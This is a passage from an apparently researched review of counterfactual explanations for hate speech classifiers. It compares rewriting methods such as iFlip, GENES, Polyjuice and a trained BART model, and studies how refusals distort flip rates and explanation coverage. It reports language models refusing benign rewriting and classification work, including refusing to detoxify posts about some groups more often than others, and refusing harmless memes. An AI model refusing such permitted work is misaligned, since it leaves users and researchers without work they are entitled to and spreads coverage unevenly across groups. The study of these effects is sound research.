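The same contrast appears in harmless tasks. The label of a film review often depends on a few adjectives, but whether one sentence follows from another depends on what both of them claim. One of the comparison methods in *iFlip* picks out the most important quarter of the words and tells the model to change them. With Llama 3.3 70B, it flipped 89% of the labels for film reviews but only 27% to 31% for sentence pairs. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that a film review needed only a new adjective, while sentence pairs needed changes to people, actions or relations.

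Researchers can easily mistake a rewriter's failure for a property of the text. When Moskovskiy and colleagues built their detoxification data set, they classed a text as "non-detoxifiable" if the rewrite changed its toxicity score by less than half the original value. This is a practical filter, but a better rewriter might have succeeded with some of those texts. Likewise, researchers can't conclude that a post needs a large edit until they have searched thoroughly for a smaller one.

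Some texts can't be changed without large edits, but that explains only part of what models change. It doesn't explain the clearest cases of drift, such as ChatGPT's version of the "chinese virus" tweet, where changing one word would have been enough.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A researcher could separate the four causes by varying one at a time. The main measure would be excess edits, the number of edits in a successful rewrite minus the number in the smallest known successful rewrite.

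| Possible cause | What to vary | Expected result if it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Two copies of one model, only one of them trained on safety examples | Fewer excess edits without safety training, mainly on hateful posts |
| Instruction | "Remove all hate" or "change only enough to flip the label" | Fewer excess edits with the second wording |
| Hidden boundary | Hide the classifier's score or show it after each draft | Fewer excess edits when the score is visible, with as many label flips |
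| The text | Hate in one word or in the claim | More edits for claims, but no more excess edits |

With two settings for each, there are 16 combinations, and every post would go through the eight that apply to it. Short posts would work best because a program can search them more thoroughly. There are only 1,022 ways to delete some but not all of the words in a ten-word post, so a program can run every result through the classifier. People could then look for substitutions that beat the best deletion. Repeating the test on harsh product reviews of the same length, with a sentiment classifier as the target, would show which effects depend on the text being hateful.

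The safety comparison is the hardest to set up. A model straight from its initial training follows instructions poorly, so comparing it with a finished chatbot would mix the effects of safety training with those of everything else the chatbot has learned. The comparison needs two copies of the same model, both trained in the same way to follow instructions. Only one should also be trained to refuse harmful requests and prefer inoffensive answers. Using a system prompt like the one Bonaldi and colleagues used would be easier, but it would again test the effect of an instruction rather than of safety training.

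Nobody appears to have run this experiment, though existing studies cover parts of it. Bonaldi and colleagues switched a guardrail on and off using hateful posts, but their study had no edits to measure. Mayne and colleagues changed the instruction, and *iFlip* showed the model the classifier's verdict. Both studies measured edits, but on harmless data. Changing the instruction or showing the score requires no new training, so a researcher with flagged posts and access to the target classifier could test those two causes first.

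## What goes wrong in explanations built on these rewrites?

When a language model refuses to rewrite a post, an automatic check can count its apology as a successful rewrite. If the check detects the refusal, the post gets no explanation, and this happens more often to posts about some groups than about others. An over-corrected rewrite changes the label, but the reader can't tell which of its many changes mattered. Even short, hand-written counterfactuals had some unwelcome effects on readers in an experiment with 283 people.

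### Refusals that count as label flips

A refusal such as "I can't assist with that request" contains no hate. If a program sends it to the target classifier as a candidate rewrite, the classifier will probably label it not hateful, and the program will record a label flip.

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, tested how automatic tools score refusals in bias audits rather than in rewriting. Three open models answered questions about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, and 154 of the answers were refusals. A classifier trained on toxic comments flagged none of them. Four language models then judged whether the same refusals were biased, and the share each flagged ranged from almost none to 99%. A hate speech classifier is more like the toxicity classifier than like these judges, so it would probably not flag refusals either.

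Suppose a platform asks a language model to rewrite 1,000 flagged posts. The model refuses 300, and 420 of its other 700 answers flip the label.

| What the program counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All answers that the classifier labels not hateful | (300 + 420) / 1,000 | 72% |
| Real rewrites that flip the label | 420 / 700 | 60% |
| Flagged posts that get a working rewrite | 420 / 1,000 | 42% |

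More generally, let r be the share of posts that the model refuses to rewrite and v be the flip rate among its real rewrites. The careless check gives a rate of r + (1 − r)v, but only (1 − r)v of the posts have a working rewrite, so the check overstates that share by r.

This can also put rewriters in the wrong order. A second model that never refused and flipped 65% of the labels would produce 650 working rewrites, compared with 420 from the first model. It would still score lower on the check, at 65% compared with 72%.

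The later steps of the explanation pipeline catch only some of these errors. A fluency filter doesn't remove apologies, because they are fluent. A filter that keeps the candidate closest to the original post will select a real rewrite over an apology if it has both. But if the model refused every time, the only candidate is an apology, and the reader sees it beside the original post, presented as the version the platform would have allowed.

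Removing refusals before the check solves most of the problem if the filter finds them. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) asked models for toxic remarks about social groups. Fixed rules identified 24.5% of the answers as refusals, while a trained classifier identified 29.5%. People read 100 answers that only the classifier had flagged, and 98 were refusals. If the classifier also found all the refusals that the rules did, the rules missed about one in six. In the invented example, a filter with that miss rate would leave in about 50 of the 300 refusals, and the measured flip rate would be 63% instead of 60%.

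### Refusals stored as hate

Sen and colleagues ran into the opposite error while producing training data. When ChatGPT refused to make a harmless text hateful, their filter caught the refusal only if it contained the phrase "As a language model". The refusals it missed entered the data as examples of hate.

These errors came to light when they measured how much each text helped a classifier to predict its stored label. The measure is

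log₂ p(label | text) − log₂ p(label | no text)

A negative value means the text makes the stored label seem less likely. Four of the five hate speech rewrites with the lowest values were ChatGPT refusals. One of them is labelled as hate but recommends "respect and kindness in all communications".

The four refusals scored between −4.38 and −3.69. If the two labels were about equally common, the classifier gave the label "hate" a probability of only 2% to 4%. It still classified the refusals as harmless, even though its training data included such messages labelled as hate. This is further evidence that a hate speech classifier would count a refusal as a label flip.

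Sen and colleagues don't report how many refusals remained in the data, so it is unknown how much the refusals harmed classifiers trained on it. Refusals to remove hate would be harder to find by looking for mislabelled examples, because their stored label, "not hateful", is correct. However, a classifier trained on an apology learns nothing about the post it replaced.

In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to classify memes, and it refused 144 of the 487 in their analysis. They recorded each refusal as "hateful" with a confidence of 0.9 because they assumed that the model's safety filters respond to hate. Their own examples contradict this assumption. The model refused a meme about the evolution of India since independence, which the data set labels as not hateful.

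Their paper states that the performance figures cover only the 343 memes the model agreed to classify. But the four cells of the results table add to 487, so the table seems to include the refusals. If it does, 144 of the 217 memes in the "hateful" column were refusals, and the model called only 73 memes hateful.

A refusal is a missing answer, and both labels misrepresent it. Researchers should record it as a third outcome.

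### Whose posts go unexplained

A program that recognises every refusal still can't explain the posts the model refused. Im and colleagues found that, in detoxification, models refuse posts about nationality about twice as often as posts about gender. The next example, also invented, uses refusal rates of 33% and 16% and assumes that 60% of the real rewrites flip the label.

| | Posts about nationality | Posts about gender |
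|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refusals | 330 | 160 |
| Real rewrites | 670 | 840 |
| Working rewrites | 402 | 504 |
| Flip rate if refusals count as flips | 73% | 66% |

People who wrote about nationality would receive a fifth fewer explanations than people who wrote about gender. But a check that counts refusals as flips would make the pipeline appear to work better for the nationality group.

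Kashif and colleagues observed a similar reversal in their bias audits. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none. An audit that deletes refusals before scoring can't detect this gap, but including them made the measured bias smaller because most refusals looked unbiased. One judge model flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans when refusals were excluded, and 2.03 times as often when they were included.

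They conclude that no tool that scores one answer at a time can detect unequal refusals, however accurate, because the inequality only appears when someone compares the groups. They recommend publishing a refusal rate for each group next to the scores. For counterfactuals, this would mean reporting coverage for each group the posts target.

Small technical details can hide the gap. In a second set of prompts, Llama refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. The original filter gave a ratio of only 1.15 because it missed 20 refusals about North Koreans that spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one.

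An average for a broad category such as "religion" or "nationality" can also hide differences between groups. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured refusals of harmful requests, which models are supposed to decline. All the models refused requests about Jews or Muslims most often and requests about Taoists least often. Mexicans were always among the three nationalities with the most refusals, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among those with the fewest. If models behave similarly when asked to remove hate, a category average would conceal which groups lack explanations.

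Im and colleagues found that models generally refused to rewrite the more toxic posts in a data set, so the remaining explanations would mostly concern milder ones. This can mislead an auditor even when every explanation is correct.

Suppose a classifier flagged 200 of the 1,000 posts about nationality only because they named a country, and the other 800 because they were severely abusive. The rewriter refuses 5% of the mild posts and 40% of the abusive ones, which again makes 330 refusals. It rewrites 190 mild posts and 480 abusive ones. If all these rewrites work, the auditor will conclude that 28% of the flags were due to a country's name, when the true share is 20%.

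### Why a large edit explains little

If changing one word flips the label, the reader knows that word made the difference, but any of 2ᵏ − 1 combinations of changes might have been enough to flip it when a rewrite changes k words.

| Changed words | Combinations that could account for the flip |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 14 | 16,383 |

In the study by Sen and colleagues, ChatGPT changed about fourteen words on average when rewriting hate speech. But even three changes can mislead a reader. A rewrite of "Canadians lower our wages, crowd our schools and should leave" might reverse all three claims, even if a lenient classifier had flagged only the last. The author would see three highlighted words and could reasonably conclude that the platform also forbids complaints about wages and schools.

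The figure of 16,383 overstates the practical difficulty, because many of the combinations would be ungrammatical and a program with access to the classifier could test the rest. But the reader doesn't have that access, and some rewrites can't be tested this way at all. ChatGPT's version of the "chinese virus" tweet is an entirely new sentence, so a program couldn't restore the original wording one change at a time.

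Mayne and colleagues use a medical example to show how an overshoot makes advice too strict. A model predicts a high risk of heart disease for a man with a blood pressure of 135, and its explanation is that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. Suppose the prediction changes at 130. The explanation is then true, but it gives the patient a target 20 points lower than necessary. An over-corrected post also sets too strict a standard when it implies that a platform requires politeness, although deleting one phrase would have been enough.

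Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that even a small edit changes the wording as well as the fact it is meant to change. When they switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1% of its answers, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 14.9% figure is therefore not enough on its own to show gender bias.

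They therefore propose comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same number of tokens. When they applied this method to an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. They still found a small but clear gender bias when models had to identify people's occupations from their biographies.

The same comparison would be useful for the "chinese virus" tweet. Replacing "chinese" with "corona" changed the classifier's label, but the tweet was close to the threshold, so replacing "scare" with "frighten" might have changed it too. If so, the first change would be weak evidence that the nationality caused the flag. An auditor who wants to claim that a classifier reacts to nationalities should make both kinds of edit to many posts and compare how often each changes the label.

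Language models asked to change one quality of a text tend to change others too. *RATE* (2024) used them to alter a single quality, such as sentiment, and measured the effect on a reward model, a program that scores other models' answers. It then had the language model reverse its rewrites. If only the sentiment had changed, the scores should have returned to their original distribution. They did not, which means the rewriting had also affected other qualities, such as grammar or tone. This test would be awkward to apply to hate speech because the second rewrite would have to make the text hateful again.

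### The choice of judge

The measured flip rate also depends on which model assigns the labels. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had several models judge the same rewrites of news articles, film reviews and sentence pairs, and recruited 90 people to label some of the rewrites. The table gives the results for 45 rewrites of each kind by Qwen2.5 7B, using the same prompting method.

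| Texts | Flip rate according to people | Lowest of seven judges | Highest of seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 80% | 31% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 62% | 84% | 93% |
| Sentence pairs | 100% | 60% | 80% |

For the news articles, one judge counted more than twice as many flips as another. The judges counted too few flips for news and too many for film reviews, so researchers can't correct the error with a fixed adjustment. Across all the experiments, even the best judges differed from people by an average of 23 percentage points.

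Models that were accurate on ordinary texts were not necessarily good judges of the rewrites. A version of BERT trained on the news data scored 95 out of 100 on the original articles, but as a judge it found that only 31% of the rewrites had flipped. Edited texts can combine clues that rarely appear together in the training data. One rewrite inserted "stock market" into a report on a baseball game, and a judge model's reasoning led it to the label "business" although the article still described the game.

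The human labels are also imperfect. Agreement between annotators was moderate (a kappa of 0.55), and the researchers suspect that inserted keywords swayed the people labelling the sentence pairs. With only 45 rewrites per group, a measured human flip rate of 80% means the true rate could plausibly be from about 66% to 89%. None of the texts were hate speech, which people disagree about even more readily when labelling.

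These problems matter most for data augmentation. They affect counterfactual explanations only if a researcher uses another model as a stand-in for the target classifier, for instance to avoid paying a commercial service for each query. The stand-in may accept a rewrite that the real classifier would still flag, so a user who follows the explanation and posts the rewrite will have it removed again. The stand-in may also reject a rewrite that flips the real classifier's label, so the auditor misses a flaw.

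If the target classifier is itself a language model, it should label the rewrite in a new conversation. Mayne and colleagues did this because the model's first prediction, if still visible, could bias the second.

### What counterfactuals did to their readers

Nguyen and colleagues tested how counterfactual explanations affect people who do moderation work. They showed the same 12 tweets to 283 crowdworkers in the United States, about half of them Asian, and asked each person to judge whether each tweet was hateful. The classifier had flagged all 12 as anti-Asian hate, but only six were hateful according to the reference labels.

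One group of 93 people saw only the tweets. A second group of 97 also saw saliency maps, which highlight the words that most influenced the classifier. The remaining 93 saw counterfactuals with the changed words highlighted. The researchers, not a language model, wrote these counterfactuals and checked them with the classifier, so the experiment shows how counterfactuals can affect readers when there are no refusals and little over-correction.

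Participants rated six negative feelings, including fear and anger, from 1 to 5 before and after the task. Among those who saw counterfactuals, the total rose by 4.1 points for Asian participants and 1.7 for non-Asian participants (p = 0.045). Neither of the other groups showed a significant gap between Asian and non-Asian participants. The counterfactuals did not make the task more upsetting overall, since the average rise was 2.9 points with them and 3.4 without any explanation.

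The counterfactuals may also have increased prejudice slightly. Before and after the task, participants rated their agreement with three negative statements about China or Asia on a five-point scale. If S is the first rating and S′ the second, the score for "stereotype activation" is

(1/3) · Σ max(0, S′ − S)

It averaged 0.19 with counterfactuals and 0.10 without an explanation (p = 0.023). The difference equals one extra one-point increase on one statement for every three or four participants.

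The score ignores decreases, so small variations in people's answers raise it even if their views haven't changed. Two of the three statements are about the Chinese Communist Party, such as whether it spies on innocent people, and agreeing with them doesn't necessarily show prejudice against Asians. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that some counterfactuals made hateful language seem acceptable. One counterfactual removed the hashtag #ChineseVirus but still called Chinese people losers, and participants read that the AI no longer considered it hateful. The experiment did not test this explanation.

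Asian participants in the counterfactual group took 257 seconds for the 12 tweets, while the others took 349 (p = 0.012). Nguyen and colleagues warn that this could tempt a platform to assign such posts to moderators from the targeted group, who would finish sooner but suffer more.

These results need replication. With five measures, three conditions and two ethnic groups, the researchers could make at least 30 comparisons, and chance alone would make one or two of them significant at the 5% level. A strict correction for 30 tests requires a p-value below 0.0017, and none of the p-values here is that low. The participants were also crowdworkers who judged a dozen tweets, not moderators who read such posts every day.

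The paper also reports that people judged the tweets less accurately with counterfactuals than with saliency maps, but this result is unreliable. The printed averages (46.5% and 47.6%) and standard deviations imply an effect size of about 0.10, not the reported 0.34.

Rewrites by a language model might have different effects. ChatGPT's version of the "chinese virus" tweet contains nothing hateful, so it is less likely to make an insult seem acceptable. But it doesn't help a moderator decide whether the classifier was right about the original, and it gives the moderator a second, longer text to read. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with rewrites of this kind.

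## Which methods produce better counterfactuals?

The safest way to explain a hate speech classifier's decision is to produce several small edits, run each through the target classifier, and show the reader the smallest edit that changes the label. People, language models or a simple program that deletes words can supply the edits. Nobody appears to have compared all three sources on the same hateful posts. The published tests of two newer methods, GENES and iFlip, did not involve removing hate.

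### Human edits with a classifier check

Nguyen and colleagues wrote two candidates per tweet and flipped the label of 12 out of 13 tweets. If both candidates flipped the label, they kept the first or less modified one. They dropped the remaining tweet, "Shut up. Taiwan is not China", because the classifier still labelled both candidates as hate.

That tweet was not hateful, so whoever rewrote it had no hateful phrase to remove and could only guess what the classifier had reacted to. The success rate of 12 out of 13 also overstates performance, because the classifier had flagged these tweets with the least confidence.

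The main drawback is time. At four to five minutes per text, 1,000 flagged posts would take between 67 and 83 hours. That is practical for an audit or a test set, but not for a platform that has to explain every decision.

Counterfactuals written with a carefully guided prompt can be close to human edits in quality as training data. *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) removed one part of speech at a time, such as all the verbs, from a set of texts. If a classifier's accuracy then fell by more than a set amount, that part of speech was treated as relevant to the label. The prompt listed each text's relevant words and told GPT-4o mini to change as few of them as possible.

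A sexism classifier trained without any rewrites classified only 49% of human-written counterfactuals correctly. Training with SALAD raised this to 88%, and training with human rewrites raised it to 92%. On a separate data set, the two were almost equal, at about 83%. The first test favours the human rewrites because they came from the same collection as the test texts. SALAD also changed how the classifier learned, so its improvement can't be attributed to its rewrites alone.

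### Polyjuice

Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on pairs of similar sentences. The user supplies a sentence and a control code for the type of edit, such as negation, insertion or deletion, and can mark the words to change. Polyjuice then fills in the marked places.

Polyjuice's control codes specify the kind of edit but not the label it should produce. Polyjuice also has no information about the target classifier, so it flips labels only by chance. This helps explain why its edits were the smallest in the comparison by Sen and colleagues but usually left the text sexist or hateful.

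The edits can also distort the meaning. Besides the "christmas virus", Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a crude joke in which the writer claims to have given his penis the coronavirus. Polyjuice replaced one word, so that the writer "gave my son the coronavirus". The new sentence is fluent, has no swearing and would score almost perfectly on edit distance, but it turns the joke into a report of a sick child.

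Polyjuice is small enough to run on a researcher's own computer and doesn't refuse requests on moral grounds, but it still returned nothing for 44% of the sexist texts.

The weaknesses of automatic rewrites may matter less when they are used as training data. Younus reports that a mixture of rewrites from Polyjuice and ChatGPT can outperform manual ones. The project turned hateful texts into harmless ones but did not do the reverse.

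### GENES

GENES (Gradient-assisted Energy-based Sampling) searches for a rewrite that has the wanted label and stays close to the original. Van Supranes, Peng and colleagues (2025) developed it for data augmentation in *Enhancing Hate Speech Classifiers through a Gradient-assisted Energy-based Counterfactual Text Generation Strategy*. They used it to turn harmless Reddit comments into hateful ones, but explaining why a post was flagged requires the reverse. The same search could remove hate if the wanted label were "not hateful", though they did not test this.

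Let x be the original, x′ a candidate and y′ the wanted label. GENES gives each candidate two "energies", for which lower is better, and combines them into a score g, for which higher is better:

E_label = −log p(y′ | x′)

E_sim = −0.75 · log BERTScore(x′, x) − 0.25 · log BLEU(x′, x)

g(x′) = exp(−β₁ · E_label − β₂ · E_sim)

Here p is the probability that a classifier gives to the wanted label. BERTScore compares the meanings of the words in context, and BLEU counts shared words and word pairs. The weights β₁ and β₂ set the importance of the label and of similarity. With both at 10, the setting that gave the best balance, the formula simplifies to

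g(x′) = (p · BERTScore^0.75 · BLEU^0.25)^10

The search then repeats the following steps, 40 times in the main test:

1. The language model Flan-T5 Large proposes a new version of the current text.
2. The program compares the scores of the two versions. It tends to accept a better version, but sometimes accepts a worse one so that the search doesn't get stuck.
3. It rejects any version whose BERTScore is below a fixed minimum, whatever its other qualities.

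At the end, the program returns the version with the highest g. The probability of acceptance in step 2 is

min(1, [g(new) · q(current | new)] / [g(current) · q(new | current)])

where q is the probability that Flan-T5 would propose one text when given the other. The q terms correct for changes that the model proposes more readily than their reverse.

The fixed minimum BERTScore excludes candidates that lose too much of the original meaning, even if the classifier is confident in their label. Suppose candidate A has p = 0.9, a BERTScore of 0.86 and a BLEU of 0.2, while candidate B has 0.6, 0.93 and 0.5. Candidate A changes the original much more, but its g is about three times as high. With a minimum of 0.875, the program rejects A and can keep B. BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so this limit is stricter than it looks. Even a method that often replaced the whole comment averaged 0.85.

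A strict limit wastes many proposals, and the "gradient-assisted" part of GENES reduces this waste. As Flan-T5 writes each word, the program calculates which small change to the model's internal state would make the wanted label more likely, and makes that change. A penalty keeps the model's word choices close to what they would have been without the change. As a result, more proposals already have the wanted label when the search evaluates them.

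Van Supranes and colleagues tested five methods, all using Flan-T5 Large, on 300 harmless comments. In the last column, a text counts as flipped if either the classifier or GPT-4o mini labelled it abusive.

| Method | Classified as abusive | Classified as hate | Mean BERTScore | Flipped and still similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with five examples | 11% | 3% | 0.94 | 12% |
| Gradient steering alone (CASPer) | 61% | 48% | 0.85 | 12% |
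| Energy-based search alone | 83% | 71% | 0.86 | 22% |
| Search with a minimum BERTScore | 54% | 40% | 0.89 | 36% |
| GENES (search, minimum and steering) | 50% | 35% | 0.91 | 42% |

GENES most often flipped the label while preserving the content, although it did not flip the most labels overall. Much of the improvement came from the minimum BERTScore, the simplest part of the method. Steering added 6 percentage points, or 18 texts. That could be chance, although GENES also led by 5 and 9 points under two other settings on the same comments.

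For example, the unrestricted search replaced "You could just stay in your state" with a statement that people are unwelcome in America because of their race. GENES kept the sentence and added that the person could be stupid there. This edit is closer to the original, but it insults a person rather than a group. Van Supranes and colleagues found that such insults were common, so even the 35% classified as hate may be too high under a stricter definition.

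They attribute the poor result for prompting to safeguards against offensive content. A simpler explanation is that Flan-T5 is a weak editor that often copies its input. It also usually failed when Sen and colleagues asked it to remove sexism, a request that safeguards should not block. The comparison therefore shows that GENES works better than prompting with a small model, but not that it would produce better counterfactuals than prompting a current large model.

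The generated texts gave mixed results as training data. The researchers trained a classifier on 5,000 real comments, with and without 800 generated texts, and measured macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed hate and false alarms (higher is better). Adding the generated texts barely changed the score on comments from the same source (0.829 to 0.830). The score rose from 0.696 to 0.750 on AbuseEval, a collection with many general insults, but fell from 0.681 to 0.578 on LatentHate, which counts only attacks on groups. The average over the three sets fell from 0.735 to 0.719.

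Guiding the search with a classifier trained on LatentHate instead raised the average to 0.745. The classifier thus determines what kind of edit the search produces. An auditor who wants to explain a classifier's decisions can use that classifier to guide the search.

GENES is slow, taking about 14 minutes for 25 rounds, so the researchers recommend it for work that can wait. The steering also requires access to the internals of the language model and a compatible classifier. An auditor of a commercial service could still use the search and the minimum BERTScore, which need only the service's scores.

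### iFlip

GENES generates many candidates without feedback and then filters them. iFlip instead gives a language model the original, the failed candidate and feedback on what went wrong before each new attempt. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) normally allow up to five more attempts after the first and stop as soon as a candidate flips the label. Their tests on film reviews showed how much a rewriter gains from seeing the classifier's verdict.

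The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its prediction, a list of influential words, or the language model's written critique of its own attempt. A fourth version combines all three. The table compares a single prompt with the version of iFlip that uses written feedback. Both use Llama 3.3 70B as the rewriter and BERT as the target classifier.

| Texts | Label flips, single prompt | Label flips, iFlip | Similarity, single prompt | Similarity, iFlip |
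|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92% | over 99% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| News articles | 42% | 90% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Sentence pairs, first sentence edited | 40% | 57% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Sentence pairs, second sentence edited | 53% | 68% | 0.93 | 0.86 |

For film reviews, iFlip improved both measures. For news articles, it more than doubled the number of flips, but the rewrites kept much less of the original. Similarity fell faster after the fourth round, so Wang and colleagues suggest stopping after three or four rounds when closeness to the original matters.

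The chance to try again seems to matter more than the content of the feedback. When the smaller model OLMo2 7B edited the first sentence of each pair, it flipped 51% of the labels without feedback, 59% with a list of influential words, and 67% with a list of randomly chosen words. OLMo2 also took longer with written feedback, needing 17.9 hours for the news articles compared with 7.3 hours when the feedback was the classifier's confidence.

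Three people rated the explanations for ten news articles on a six-point scale. Their overall satisfaction averaged 5.1 for iFlip, 2.9 for the single prompt and 2.7 for a prompt that listed important words. The gap is large, but such a small sample is only weak evidence of how readers in general would respond.

Rewrites that iFlip fitted to one classifier often failed with another. With a list of influential words as feedback, OLMo2's news rewrites flipped 80% of BERT's labels but only 54% of RoBERTa's. An auditor who uses a free model as a stand-in for a commercial service should therefore expect many of the explanations to be wrong.

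iFlip has no published results on hateful text, and there its stopping rule would create a problem. It would probably accept a refusal as a label flip and stop there. A version for hate speech would need to check for refusals before it consults the classifier. Researchers have cut false refusals sharply on the benign task of detoxification, but the check would still be necessary.

### Small models trained to rewrite

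A small model trained on pairs of hateful and harmless texts can avoid refusals altogether, because it has learned only to rewrite. Yuan and colleagues trained BART on 80% of the pairs in ParaDeHate and tested it on another 10%, alongside older detoxification methods that had not been trained on this data.

| Method | Accepted as non-toxic | Content preservation | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (source of the training pairs) | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
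| BART trained on ParaDeHate | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CondBERT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Mask&Infill | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

Mask&Infill hides the toxic words and has BERT fill the gaps. It preserved the content but left more than half of the posts toxic. CondBERT also replaces individual words, but it favours harmless replacements more strongly. Its output was almost never fluent. ParaGeDi paraphrases the whole sentence while a second model steers it towards harmless wording.

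BART came closest to GPT-4o mini and preserved slightly more of the content. It is also far cheaper to run, and a platform can keep the posts on its own computers. These are good reasons to use a trained rewriter when coverage matters most.

The weakness of the BART copy trained on GPT-4o mini's rewrites is that it also learned to edit heavily, unlike the copy trained on human rewrites. For counterfactual explanations, the best training pairs would be short human edits that change only what is needed to change the label.

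The test set also contains only posts that GPT-4o mini rewrote. BART would presumably return something for the 3,629 posts that GPT-4o mini never rewrote, but the quality of those rewrites is unknown. These posts are the main reason for wanting a rewriter that doesn't refuse, so a fair test would have people check a sample of BART's rewrites of them.

### Choosing among several candidates

Any rewriter can produce several candidates, and a program can pick the closest one that works. If C is the set of candidates, the program returns

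x̂ = argmin d(x, x′), over all x′ in C with f(x′) ≠ f(x)

This is the definition of a counterfactual rewrite, restricted to texts that somebody has written. If each candidate independently has a 30% chance of flipping the label, five candidates give an 83% chance of at least one flip (1 − 0.7⁵). Candidates from the same model tend to resemble each other, so the real gain is smaller.

The order of the checks matters. In an invented example, the original sentence is "The filthy Canadians next door have repainted their fence", and the classifier flags anything that scores 0.70 or more.

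| Candidate | Word edits | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dirty Canadians next door have repainted their fence | 1 | 0.78 | Reject, still flagged |
| The Canadians next door have repainted their fence | 1 | 0.35 | Keep |
| Our new neighbours have repainted their fence | 5 | 0.05 | Reject, larger than necessary |
| I can't help with that request | 9 | 0.02 | Reject, a refusal |

A program that chose the lowest score would return the refusal. If it excluded refusals but still chose the lowest score, it would return the sentence about neighbours, which no longer mentions Canadians. The program should use the score only to check whether a candidate qualifies, then use edit distance to choose among those that do.

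If every qualifying candidate makes many changes to the original, a program can reduce the number of changes in the best one. It puts back one original word or phrase at a time, reruns the classifier, and keeps each restoration that leaves the new label in place. For a rewrite with 14 changes, this takes at most 105 checks, even if the program starts again after every successful restoration (14 + 13 + … + 1). Every change that remains is necessary, although a different rewrite with fewer changes may exist. The procedure doesn't work for completely new sentences.

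### Explanations without a rewriter

Saliency maps explain a decision by highlighting words in the original post. Nguyen and colleagues made theirs with LIME, a program that needs only the classifier's scores. LIME creates many copies of the post with random words missing, has the classifier score each copy, and fits a simple equation to the results:

score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if a copy contains word i and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wᵢ estimates how much the word adds to the score, and the map colours the words with the largest weights.

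Saliency maps avoid refusals and over-correction because they don't require a language model to write anything. Readers also don't have to read a second version of a hateful post. In the experiment, people who saw saliency maps reported a smaller rise in distress than people who saw no explanation (1.7 points compared with 3.4).

However, a saliency map doesn't show what would have changed the decision. If a post contains two slurs and either one is enough for a flag, both will probably be highlighted, and the author may delete one and find that the post is still flagged. The weights are also estimated from randomly altered copies of the post, so they can differ slightly between runs.

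Word deletion directly tests which words must be removed to change the label. A program removes each word in turn, then each pair, then each group of three, and stops when the label changes. For a 16-word tweet, this takes at most 696 checks (16 + 120 + 560). In the example with two slurs, the program would find that both must be removed.

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) traces counterfactual explanations for text to a 2014 paper by Martens and Provost. It presents a method for finding the parts of a prompt that lead a language model to produce, for example, toxic output. Because such output varies from run to run, the method looks for changes in its probability. The search is simpler for hate speech classifiers, which usually give the same text the same score.

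Two of their design choices also apply to hate speech. The program can remove whole sentences instead of words, which saves time on long posts. It can also replace the removed words with underscores to mark where text is missing. Either choice may change which words appear in the explanation, so an auditor should state which they used.

Deletion can leave broken sentences unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the label may then change because the text is strange, not because a hateful word is gone. Deletion also can't replace one group name with another or turn a hostile claim into a harmless one. But deleting toxic words was enough for about half of the flagged posts in ParaDeHate. A sensible pipeline would therefore try deletion first and send only the remaining posts to a language model, which would reduce cost and refusals.

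### The methods compared

The percentages in the table come from different texts, tasks and classifiers, so they show each method's strengths and weaknesses but cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Refusals | Label flips | Minimality | Cost | Tested on hate speech? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human edits, checked by the classifier | None | 12 of 13 tweets | High | Minutes of work per text | Yes |
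| One prompt to a chat model | 3% to 33% in English detoxification | 86% for sexism (ChatGPT, 2023) | Low | Low | Yes |
| Polyjuice | None, but no output for 44% of sexist texts | Few | High, but often changes the sense | Low | Yes |
| GENES | None expected | 35% to hate, 50% to abuse | Medium | High | Only for adding hate |
| iFlip (Llama 3.3 70B, written feedback) | Depends on the model | 57% to over 99% | Varies with the task | Several model calls per text | No |
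| BART trained on ParaDeHate | None expected | 95% accepted as non-toxic | Medium | Low after training | Yes, for detoxification |
| Saliency map | None | Not applicable | No edit | Many classifier calls | Yes |
| Word deletion | None | About half of flagged posts | High, but can break the grammar | Low for short posts | Yes, for detoxification |

The table omits choosing among candidates because that step can improve any method that writes text. For an audit of a few dozen posts, human edits with a classifier check are still best. For thousands of posts, the evidence favours trying deletion first, then generating several candidates with a language model or a trained rewriter, with a refusal check and a shortening step.

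### What a study should report

Better comparisons would require studies to publish the same basic figures:

1. Coverage, counted over all flagged posts, including those that the researchers dropped after a refusal or a failed check.
2. The method for detecting refusals and its error rate on a sample that people have labelled. Partial refusals need their own count.
3. Label flips according to the target classifier and, separately, according to people. Cases where the two disagree deserve examples.
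4. Edit size in words, divided by the length of the post, for successful rewrites only. The median is more informative than the mean here, because a few completely new sentences can dominate an average. A comparison with the smallest successful deletion would show how much of the edit was unnecessary.
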